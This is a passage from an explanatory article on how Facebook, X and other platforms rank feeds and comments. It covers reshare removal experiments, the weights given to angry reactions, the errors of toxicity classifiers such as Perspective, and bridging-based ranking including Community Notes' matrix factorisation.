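News became less visible on Facebook over the next few years, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes this to changes in the ranking. It is hard to say how much the 2021 rule contributed, because Meta was also moving away from politics in other ways. Social Media Today speculated that Instagram had left comments out of its main signals for a similar reason, to dampen divisive discussion without penalising posts for their content. The fall in visibility also doesn't show whether the news that people still saw was any better.

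### A feed without reshares

In late 2020, Meta and a group of university researchers tested the effect of removing reshares from the feed. Facebook showed invitations to 14.6 million US adults, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take surveys and share data on their activity, according to Iyer. The project ran several experiments at once. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), from lead author Andrew Guess's university, puts the reshare experiment at about 23,000 users. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* gives 7,730, possibly because it counts only one of the groups.

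From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook removed all reshared posts, whether from friends, groups or pages, from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of volunteers. The control group kept the normal feed. The participants were unusually heavy users, so the researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active to estimate the effect on Facebook users in general.

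Reshares make up about a quarter of the posts people see on Facebook, so removing them was a large change to the feed, but people didn't leave. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US monthly user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, which is about 5% less time than the control group. The group without reshares clicked and reacted less, but showed no significant move to other platforms.

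The content changed more than the time people spent. The proportion of the feed made up of friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points, while posts from groups rose by 8 points and posts from pages by 2. Users saw much less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources. R Street Institute reports that untrustworthy material fell by nearly a third. Iyer reports a much steeper fall, from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed, though these figures may refer to all political news.

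| Source of posts in the feed | Normal feed | Without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Politically like-minded | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Politically moderate | 22.6% | 26.2% |

Without reshares, people saw slightly less content from both political sides and more from the middle. They also saw more uncivil content, according to a news report in *Science* quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Removing reshares reduced unreliable material but didn't make the feed more polite, which suggests that the two problems need separate remedies.

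The researchers found no detectable effect on attitudes, though they had expected one. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, changed by less than 0.03 standard deviations. They also found no measurable change in disagreement on political issues, trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election, support for political violence, or how accurate people thought various factual claims were.

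News knowledge did fall in the group without reshares, by about 0.07 standard deviations. Princeton SPIA calls the reduction marked, though an effect of that size is small. Guess explained that reshares spread some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance they leave people better informed. Without reshares, users saw less reliable news as well as less unreliable news. This counts against treating every share as a sign of low quality.

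The null results on attitudes do not show that reshares are harmless. Participants' friends still had reshares in their own feeds, and publishers still had the same incentive to write posts that people would share. The experiment also lasted only three months, while people form political attitudes over years. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures, known internally as "break the glass", around the election. In the study of how posts spread, views of large misinformation trees fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote. The experiment therefore removed reshares during a period when the worst chains were already rare.

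Meta's role is another reason for some caution. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed to observe the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, though he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Princeton SPIA notes that Meta could not censor the findings and that the academic lead authors had the final say over the writing.

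*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the project, reports an experiment that directly targeted unreliable material and cut how much of it people saw in their feeds by about 70% on both platforms. This also had no measurable effect on the outcomes specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of the material. The result makes it less likely that attitudes stayed the same merely because the earlier fall in unreliable material was too small. Average users had seen relatively little of it to begin with, because a small group accounted for most of the exposure.

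## Anger and the tone of comments

A comment is at least as ambiguous as a share. People who comment on the news link may be thanking the reporter, correcting her or abusing her, and a value model that counts predicted comments gives the link the same credit for each. A platform can learn more about the response by recording which reaction buttons people press or by running a classifier on their comments.

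### Counts, buttons and classifiers

Counting comments doesn't measure their tone, and measures little of the effort behind them. Until 2020 Facebook counted a comment of a single full stop as worth 15 likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the Washington Post's report on internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked. People used such comments to push posts up the feed.

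Facebook offers "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions beside the like, so it can label a user's emotion without analysing any language. The label doesn't show what the emotion is about. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged people to press "angry" to show that they disliked a post, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often.

Readers' emotions can also differ from the tone of the post. In a study of reactions during the pandemic, described in PsyPost's *Trump's Facebook posts tended to elicit positive emotions*, even Donald Trump's antagonistic posts tended to draw positive reactions, presumably because his supporters enjoyed the attacks.

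A classifier uses the text of a comment instead. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google's parent company. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) explains that Perspective scores a comment by how closely it resembles comments that people had called toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The score runs from 0 to 1.

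The simplest way to turn the scores of individual comments into one score for the post is to average them:

comment sentiment = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here s₁ is the score of the first comment and n is the number of comments. A platform could also use the proportion of comments that score above a threshold, or give more weight to comments with many likes. Whichever it chooses, the result is the same for every viewer, and the platform can give it a positive or negative weight in the value model.

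### Two equally angry threads

Suppose a landlord writes a post defending his decision to evict a family in January, and a tenants' group writes one condemning the decision. Each post gets five comments, which a classifier scores for anger.

| Anger score | Comment on the landlord's post | Comment on the tenants' post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | You disgust me | This man disgusts me |
| 0.9 | Shame on you | Shame on him |
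| 0.8 | How do you sleep at night? | How does he sleep at night? |
| 0.7 | I'm furious for those children | I'm furious for those children |
| 0.2 | Which street was this? | Which street was this? |

Both posts have a comment sentiment of 0.70. The landlord's readers are angry with the author, while the tenants' readers share the author's anger. A platform that demotes or promotes angry threads would treat both posts the same way.

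To tell the two threads apart, the system needs a second score for each comment's stance towards the author, perhaps −0.8 in the landlord's thread and +0.8 in the tenants'. A classifier can estimate stance only if it has the post as well as the comment. "I'm furious for those children" appears in both threads, and only the post shows whose side the commenter is on. Other reactions are a rough substitute for a stance score, since people who agree with the tenants will probably like or repost their post, and people who despise the landlord are more likely to block or report him.

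The average has other weaknesses. One more calm comment, scoring 0.1, would lower either post's average to 0.60. An average of 0.5 could come from ten mildly irritated readers, or from five furious readers and five content ones. Even an accurate score describes only the minority of readers who comment.

### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook rewarded angry reactions for about three years by counting each one as five likes, as it did the other emoji reactions. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and showed a stronger feeling. Merrill and Oremus date this weight from 2017, and Cho dates it from 2016. In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted just "a little more than likes".

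Staff saw the risk early. In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, one employee asked whether the new weight would fill the feed with more "controversial than agreeable content". Another warned that it could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality political news, toxic political posts, health misinformation and anti-vaccine content. "Wow" and "haha" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to count each of several reactions as one like or as nothing. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four likes each because they seemed safer. One argument for the change was that it would be easier, and raise fewer policy concerns, than identifying toxic comments.

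At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change. One employee later wrote that the company had chosen to be cautious and not to distinguish between emotions. Facebook rejected the idea again later that year, along with a suggestion to remove the angry button.

From April 2019, Facebook could demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions by lowering their scores, though it is unclear from the documents where it did this or with what effect. Demotions at Facebook sometimes failed because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and a post with that score could still top the feed after its score was halved.

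Further research in 2020 showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook first cut the weight of each emoji reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

The two example posts show how these changes affect scores. Suppose the news link is so infuriating that our user has a 5% chance of pressing "angry" and a 5% chance of pressing "like". She has a 20% chance of liking her friend's photo and a 1% chance of pressing "love" on it. The scores below leave out comments and shares.

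| Period | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | News link | Friend's photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.215 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.220 |

The photo overtakes the link with the cut to 1.5, before Facebook treats anger any differently from love.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, people were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active.

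That conclusion may be too general, because anger was a small part of most scores. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes a week. At five points each, the angry reactions would be worth about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of what the likes contributed, while the loves would be worth 55 billion. Changing such a small signal might not noticeably affect total activity, even if anger keeps some people scrolling. Facebook also changed other weights around the same time, for instance by no longer counting single-character comments.

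The same figures support a complaint in Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, which criticises the Post for focusing on anger when the extra weight applied to all five new emojis. On these figures, the bonus mostly rewarded posts that people loved. It could still do harm in political news, where anger is much more common.

### Angry reactions and sharing in Mexico

Political news during Mexico's 2018 election campaign drew a much higher ratio of angry reactions to loves than Facebook content overall. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by De León and Trilling of nearly 17,000 political articles from the front pages of five Mexican news sites. The articles drew about 1.3 million angry reactions and 0.5 million loves on public Facebook posts. Across Facebook as a whole, loves outnumbered angry reactions by about 26 to one.

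De León and Trilling then estimated how reshares varied with each reaction, controlling for the others. The table shows the difference in reshares associated with a two-standard-deviation increase in each reaction.

| Reaction | Two standard deviations, in reactions | Difference in reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | about 970 | +21% |
| Wow | about 230 | +17% |
| Sad | about 100 | +10% |
| Love | about 380 | −14% |

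Cunningham and colleagues list love among the reactions associated with more sharing, but it was associated with less. Anger has the largest figure because angry reactions were so numerous and varied so much between articles. But each additional sad reaction was associated with about 0.09% more reshares, compared with 0.02% for each angry one. Many of the saddest articles were about tragedies such as the murder of local candidates, and people may be more willing to share grief with friends than to start an argument.

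As with other studies of share counts, extra exposure may explain part of these correlations. During the campaign Facebook counted each emoji reaction as four or five likes, and this weighting may account for part of the 21%.

### Hiding toxic text

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing what people see. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks, then hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. The researchers did not tell this group when the hiding started.

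The extension used Detoxify, an open-source classifier that predicts what fraction of human raters would call a text toxic. It hid everything that scored above 0.3, meaning that more than about three in ten raters would be expected to call it toxic. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies on the three platforms and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

People then used the platforms less. An index combining time spent, reactions, posts, advertisement views and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small change overall. The effects were larger on Facebook, where time spent fell by 1.3 minutes a day (9.2%) and advertisement views fell by 27%. On Twitter, advertisement views fell by 6%. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The posts and comments they wrote also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook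 and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote.

Hiding 7% of a feed might reduce use regardless of what the hidden text said, and the control group had nothing hidden. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that an earlier Facebook experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources without affecting time spent, and that hiding toxic text barely changed the mix of topics. They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people that didn't depend on removing anything. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%.

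This result may not conflict with Facebook's finding that activity held steady when the anger reaction lost its weight in ranking, because the two changes were very different. Facebook stopped rewarding one rare reaction, and other posts moved up to fill the space. The extension removed nearly all strongly toxic text, including comments under posts that people still saw, and put nothing in its place. A platform could probably stop rewarding anger with little effect on activity and still lose some activity if it tried to remove all hostility.

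More engagement did not clearly mean people were better off. In the survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in exchange for reading similar posts again. There was some evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests they disliked reading it. There was no such difference for a merely profane post, which people found more entertaining than a milder version. The abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision no longer includes the claim that engagement and welfare need not align.

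In an experiment covering 8 million users of a platform similar to TikTok in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for some of them. Those users saw 27% less toxic content, in this case mostly hatred of minorities, and used the platform 35% less. The fall in use is weak evidence about the effect of toxicity, since a random feed is worse in almost every way. But the fall in toxic content suggests that the usual ranking had been showing people more of it than they would see by chance.

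### Promoting constructive comments

A platform can also use tone to decide which comments to put first. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook has asked users whether a comment was high or low quality. A platform can train a prediction model on such answers, as YouTube does with its surveys. In a 2020 internal study of comment ranking, Facebook counted less engagement with bullying comments and more helpful and respectful language among the signs of quality.

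News publishers have mostly relied on tools like Perspective. Google's case study *New York Times* describes how the newspaper used Perspective to help moderators sort comments, which let it triple the number of articles that allow them. However, filtering out the worst comments does not identify good ones, since a comment like "First!" is uninformative but not toxic.

Jigsaw therefore built classifiers for what it called bridging attributes, qualities that might help people with different views talk to each other. An April 2024 TIME article, excerpted on the law and technology blog beSpacific, mentions curiosity, nuance and personal stories among them, and suggests that platforms could rank by these qualities instead of likes. Researchers have also used Perspective to re-rank whole social media feeds, but Jigsaw's own test was on news comments.

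In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 American news readers mock-ups of two New York Times comment sections, one under a political opinion piece and one under a restaurant list. Each reader saw ten comments per article, either in the newspaper's own order or selected for the highest scores on constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

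On the political article, readers rated the comments about half a standard deviation more informative and trustworthy when they were ranked by constructiveness or curiosity. Readers also found the section more interesting and expected less hostility. Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference on this article, and some readers saw the stories as emotional or biased. On the restaurant list, personal stories and constructive comments seemed more informative, but curious comments did not, because readers wanted recommendations rather than questions.

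None of the rankings made readers of either article significantly more likely to say they would return. Several readers complained that the constructive comments were too long. The classifier's scores may have partly reflected length, which is easy to fake. Saltz and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, measured only readers' impressions after a minute or two with a mock-up, so the test can't show whether people would write better comments under such a ranking.

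Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking new requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

### Classifier errors

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The errors documented in the review matter to any platform that ranks by tone, because a misread comment can move a post up or down the feed.

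One test compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. It used F1, a measure that combines the proportion of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the proportion of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1, and Perspective never scored above 0.33 at any threshold the researchers used. A classifier that found only a third of the uncivil tweets, and was wrong about two-thirds of those it flagged, would also score 0.33. Perspective was designed to measure something slightly different from incivility, which partly explains the poor result.

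Errors also differ between groups and languages. Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and slurs that their targets have reclaimed. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97, so a platform that hid comments scoring above 0.5 would hide only the English one. German text tends to get higher scores than comparable text in other languages. Outsiders can't trace the causes of these differences because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training comments or exactly how.

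Sarcasm is hard to score for a related reason. "Wonderful work, minister" might be praise under a post about a new hospital and contempt under one about a collapsed bridge. Perspective scores each text alone, so it can't tell them apart. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses hatred that depends on background knowledge, and that it labels counterspeech, or replies to hatred, as hateful. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, so abuse later in a long comment doesn't affect the result.

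Even a score that seems clear can mislead. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. Suppose that on such a set a comment scoring 0.7 really does have a 70% chance of being toxic. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds become

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

which is a probability of about 11%. If the site hid every comment that scored 0.7, about eight in nine of them would be harmless.

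The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. On a platform with a fixed threshold, comments could therefore suddenly appear less toxic even if people were writing the same way as before.

People disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a comment toxic. Tuning a classifier to each person improved accuracy by 86% on average. Some apparent classifier errors are therefore disagreements between people, which no single score could resolve.

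### What language models change

Older classifiers needed many labelled examples, up to millions according to the TIME article, even to detect simple forms of toxicity. A large language model can look for a new quality when given a written description of it. Some open models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take the definition of harmful content in their instructions. A platform could give such a model the landlord's post with its comments and ask whether readers are angry at the author or at someone else. If the model answers accurately, this would address the main weakness of the average anger score.

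Hartmann and colleagues see new problems with this, because whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as hostile, and people track versions of the instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. They conclude that no available classifier both has a fixed, citable version and states clearly what it measures.

Perspective's errors may also have affected language models. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. Because it flags African-American English and LGBTQ+ content as toxic too often, this filtering removes a disproportionate share of that text. A model trained on what remains may be worse at understanding the people whose comments Perspective misclassified.

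### The case for anger

Some Facebook employees objected to treating anger as a defect. One called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Corruption and the murder of candidates dominated Mexico's 2018 campaign, and anger was a reasonable response to accurate reports of both.

The 2019 finding that angry reactions were more frequent on bad posts doesn't mean that most posts with many angry reactions were bad. Suppose 2% of political posts are misinformation, and that 40% of these draw a lot of anger, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, 8 that drew a lot of anger would be misinformation and 98 would not. A rule that demoted them all would demote about 12 other posts for each piece of misinformation, even though misinformation was four times as likely to draw a lot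 of anger.

Those 98 posts would include plenty of partisan baiting, but they could also include the tenants' account of the eviction. People with a grievance are often angry, and so are their supporters. A classifier that rates their dialect as more hostile than it is, or labels their reply to an insult as an insult, makes the platform more likely to demote their posts.

Facebook's 2020 decision avoids much of this danger because it set the weight of angry reactions to zero instead of making it negative. The tenants' post would get no credit for angry reactions but would keep whatever it earned from likes and shares. With a negative weight, each angry reaction from a supporter would push the post further down. The evidence against rewarding anger is fairly good, since Facebook found less misinformation and no loss of activity when it stopped doing so. The case for penalising anger is much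 weaker, because the penalty would also fall on every accurate report of something outrageous.

Another approach separates disagreement from hostility. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, propose promoting controversial posts whose discussions stay respectful. They trained one set of models to recognise controversy and another to recognise what they call toxicity resilience. This kind of ranking could promote a heated argument about rent control that an ordinary toxicity filter might demote. It would help the tenants less, because their supporters are too angry at the landlord to comment respectfully.

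## Who the audience is

The landlord's post and the tenants' post drew equally angry comments, but probably from different people. A platform with data on who reacted can use it in three ways. It can predict how another user will react, for instance from whether people of her age or with similar habits liked the post. It can favour posts that suit a group the company wants to attract, such as young adults. It can also judge a post by its audience, for example by treating approval from both the left and the right as a sign of quality.

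### Predicting from age, place and similar users

A platform may know little about a new user except her age and roughly where she lives. It can first estimate her interest in a kind of post from how often people of similar age and location react to it, then correct the estimate as she uses the app.

Suppose people her age like 10% of the gaming clips they see, and the system gives this average the same weight as 20 past showings. If she likes 8 of the first 20 clips she sees, the estimate for her rises to (2 + 8) / 40 = 25%. After 80 likes in 200 showings, it is 82 / 220 = 37%, close to her own rate of 40%, and her age barely affects it. The correction only works if the system shows her some clips, and it may never show any to a 60-year-old who would love them.

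Another method, collaborative filtering, predicts a person's interest in something from people whose past behaviour resembles hers. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, used a standard version to recommend websites. It finds the ten most similar users who have visited a site and calculates

predicted rating = her average + Σ (similarity × (their rating − their average)) / Σ similarity

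Suppose our user's average rating is 2 and there are just two such neighbours. One, with a similarity of 0.8, rated the site 3 points above his average. The other, with a similarity of 0.4, rated it 1 point below hers. The predicted rating is 2 + (2.4 − 0.4) / 1.2, or about 3.7.

This formula contains no ages or addresses, but people of similar age and politics often read the same sites, so its predictions can still differ by age and politics. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) notes that the vectors large platforms learn for each user describe her history on the platform and, by implication, her opinions and worldview. Age and location would still have an influence if they were removed from the inputs.

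### Aiming at young adults

In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook's teams would make serving young adults, aged 18 to 29, their guiding aim, ahead of serving the larger number of older users. A company can pursue such an aim by changing how it judges launch tests, without adding anything about age to the value model.

Say a new ranking raises visits by 2% among young adults, who make up a fifth of users, and lowers them by 1% among everyone else. If both groups visit equally often, total visits fall by 0.4%. A company that looked only at the total would reject the change, but one that cared most about young adults might launch it. Older users would then get a slightly worse feed because the company chose to pursue young adults, even though the system predicted older users' reactions as accurately as before.

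### Heavy users

Most platforms don't choose their most influential users so deliberately. People who react a lot supply more of the data, so the system learns more from them.

If 10 of 100 users each react to 50 posts a week and the other 90 each react to 2, the 10 heavy users produce 500 of the 680 reactions, or 74%. If half of the heavy users' reactions are to political posts, compared with a tenth of everyone else's, then 39% of all reactions are to politics. The average user's share is only 14%. Anyone who used the total to measure what people want would overestimate their interest in politics almost threefold.

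A stranger's likes do not directly enter another user's scores on X, but they affect those scores through training. A model trained on every logged reaction gets far more of its examples from heavy users, so its predictions will probably be best for them. It may partly treat a light user as a heavy user who has been quiet lately.

Community Notes, the system through which X's users write and rate corrections to posts, publishes its ratings, so outsiders can measure how unequal participation is. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch*, which uses the system's original name, that raters in the pilot gave 21 ratings on average, but the median was only 8. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for more recent ratings. The coefficient is 0 if everyone gives the same number of ratings and approaches 1 if one person gives them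 all.

Between 2016 and 2018, Facebook investigated its "superusers", the people who comment, share and like the most. According to *Facebook Likes Extreme Content*, these users spread a disproportionate amount of misinformation, much of it politically divisive. Staff proposed lowering the scores of posts by superusers on the far left and far right. Facebook accepted the idea but cut the penalties by 80%, so a penalty of half a post's score, for example, would become a tenth.

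That proposal singled out people by their politics. A more neutral correction divides each person's actions by that person's total, as Bhadani and colleagues did with website visits. Someone who makes 50 of her 500 visits to one site then counts the same as someone who makes 1 of her 10 visits there. They also gave less weight to visits to sites that already had a lot of traffic.

Counting people equally makes each extra account more valuable to anyone who runs fake ones. It also gives someone who has barely used the platform the same weight as someone who uses it daily, even though the infrequent user's behaviour is a much noisier signal of what they like.

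### Audience diversity and reliable news

The size of a news source's audience is a weak indicator of its quality. Bhadani and colleagues studied the browsing of 6,890 Americans, recorded with their consent in seven periods between October 2016 and March 2019. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). The researchers measured reliability with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists had rated 3,765 sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as accountability and financial transparency. Sites that score 60 or more count as trustworthy.

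Popularity had almost no correlation with reliability, whether measured by visitors (r = 0.03) or page views (r = 0.05). Among sites with mostly Democratic audiences, those with more visitors tended to be slightly more reliable (r = 0.09). Among sites with mostly Republican audiences, the correlation was −0.12, although this could have been due to chance.

They then measured audience diversity, which is how widely the people who engage with an item differ from one another. They compared several formulas, and the variance of visitors' partisanship had the strongest relationship with reliability:

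variance = Σ (visitor's partisanship − audience average)² / number of visitors

For an audience split equally between 2 and 6, the average is 4 and every visitor is 2 points from it, so the variance is 2² = 4. For an audience split equally between 6 and 7, every visitor is half a point from the average, so the variance is 0.25. The table adds other audiences and another measure the researchers tried, entropy, which depends on how evenly visitors are spread across the seven categories but not on how far apart those categories are.

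| Audience | Average | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 2, half at 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Half at 6, half at 7 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Everyone at 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal numbers at all seven points | 4 | 4 | 1.95 |
| Half at 1, half at 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.69 |

A site read only by independents has a variance of 0, which is lower than that of a site read only by committed Republicans. If the theory is that partisan readers reward a site for flattering them, the independents' site should not get the worst score. Variance also does not distinguish a site with two opposing camps of readers from one with readers of every view, since both score 4. It gives its highest score to an audience made up entirely of strong partisans from both sides. Entropy avoids some of these problems, but it treats the 6-and-7 audience as no less diverse than the 2-and-6 one.

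Despite these flaws, variance was related to reliability. Bhadani and colleagues used a partial correlation to remove the part of the relationship that the audience's average partisanship could explain. The correlation was 0.38 when they counted each visitor once and 0.22 when they counted page views. Squaring 0.38 gives 0.14, so diversity accounts for about 14% of the variation in reliability that average partisanship leaves unexplained. Diversity could help a platform rank sites, but it would often be wrong about individual sites. The weaker correlation for page views suggests that a site's most frequent visitors reveal less about its quality than the full range of its visitors does.

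The relationship was much steeper for sites whose average visitor was a Republican. When measured by visitors, a rise of one standard deviation in variance went with about 13 more points of reliability on these sites, compared with fewer than 3 on sites whose average visitor was a Democrat. When measured by page views, the relationship on Democratic-leaning sites was too small to distinguish from zero. Nieman Lab's *How can you judge the quality of a news outlet?* (2022) calls this the "Wall Street Journal Effect". Among sites with a Republican majority, those that many Democrats also read tend to be very reliable, while those that almost only Republicans read tend not to be.

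Research on Facebook found a similar asymmetry. Michigan Public (2023) reported that more political news links reached only conservatives than reached only liberals, and that conservatives were the main audience for sites Facebook had flagged as untrustworthy. Such sites were a very small part of political news, which was about 3% of what people shared.

### A recommender that rewards diversity

To test whether this would improve recommendations, Bhadani and colleagues added a bonus to the collaborative-filtering rating:

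bonus = 1 / (1 + e^−(variance − 4.25))

The average site in their data had a variance of 4.25, which gets a bonus of 0.5. A site with an audience split between 2 and 6 gets 0.44, one split between 6 and 7 gets 0.02, and one read only by independents gets 0.01. The audience of strong partisans from both ends gets 0.99. The recommender therefore has all the same oddities as the variance.

They hid 30% of the sites each person had visited, then had both recommenders rank the hidden news sites. The top sites under ordinary collaborative filtering were less reliable than those in a ranking by people's own visits. In lists of up to 28 sites, the recommender with the bonus chose more reliable sites than ordinary filtering, a popularity ranking or a ranking by people's own visits. Reliability improved most for people who had been visiting the least reliable sites. The new rankings matched people's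 actual visits slightly less well, but the difference was statistically significant only for short lists.

This test could not show whether people would ignore or dislike the new recommendations, because the recommender only reordered sites they had already visited. Reliability scores for whole sites also cannot identify a bad article from a good newspaper. The researchers found no consistent sign that the bonus pushed trustworthy sites out of the top recommendations more often on one side of politics than the other.

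### Approval from both sides

People can visit a site without approving of it. A Democrat who visits a far-right site to be appalled by it still makes the site's audience more diverse. Bridging-based ranking avoids this problem by favouring items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Aviv Ovadya set out the idea in a 2022 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, as a way to reward people for bridging political divides instead of exploiting them.

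*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes perhaps the simplest version, which ranks each item by its approval in the group that approves of it least. Suppose 9% of left-wing viewers and 1% of right-wing viewers like our contentious news link, while 4% and 3% like a plainer account of the same events. If the groups are equal in size, the link gets more likes overall (5% versus 3.5%). But the bridging rule ranks the plainer account first, because its lowest approval in either group is 3%, compared with 1% for the link.

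In Facebook's 2020 study of comment ranking, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers found that content that engaged a politically diverse audience "tends to have much higher quality" than content that engaged a politically uniform one. Nieman Lab adds that people were much less likely to report a comment for bullying, hate or inciting violence if it had positive engagement from a diverse audience. Staff from several other platforms had also built measures of diversity and generally thought these measures correlated with quality.

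The Facebook finding is a correlation and may partly reflect the subject of the comments. A joke about the weather will appeal to both sides and rarely offend anyone. Ovadya and Thorburn warn more generally that rewarding broad approval could fill a feed with cat videos without improving political discussion.

It is unclear how much Facebook uses diversity now. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, a comment's position depends on factors such as its relevance to the post and its popularity among all viewers. A comment that one large political group loves could do well on both. In field experiments, researchers have also tried a "Diverse Approval" feed and a feed that limited extreme users.

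Bridging-based ranking is different from showing people more posts from the other side, which has weaker evidence behind it. Ovadya and Thorburn cite research suggesting that indiscriminate exposure to opponents' posts can worsen relations. Bridging-based ranking might show a conservative no more liberal posts than before, as long as liberals also value the posts she sees.

### How Community Notes finds disagreement

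Community Notes applies bridging without asking anyone about their politics. Contributors write short notes under posts they consider misleading, and others rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X, then called Twitter, began the pilot in January 2021, and Meta used X's open-source algorithm when it introduced its own notes in the United States in March 2025, according to the newsletter The Log Out Report.

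The method is matrix factorisation, which recommender systems have long used to predict what people will like. It explains each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's, fₙ, are positions on a single line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

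The computer starts with small or zero values and adjusts them all until the predictions are close to the actual ratings. Raters who repeatedly agree end up on the same side of the line. Nobody labels the sides left or right, or specifies that the line represents politics.

The fitting process also penalises large values, by 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on intercepts is heavier, the model explains approval by shared viewpoint wherever possible. As a simplified example, suppose one camp of raters is at −1 and the other at +1, μ is 0.3, and all raters are equally lenient.

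| Note | Camp at −1: "helpful" | Camp at +1: "helpful" | Overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept |
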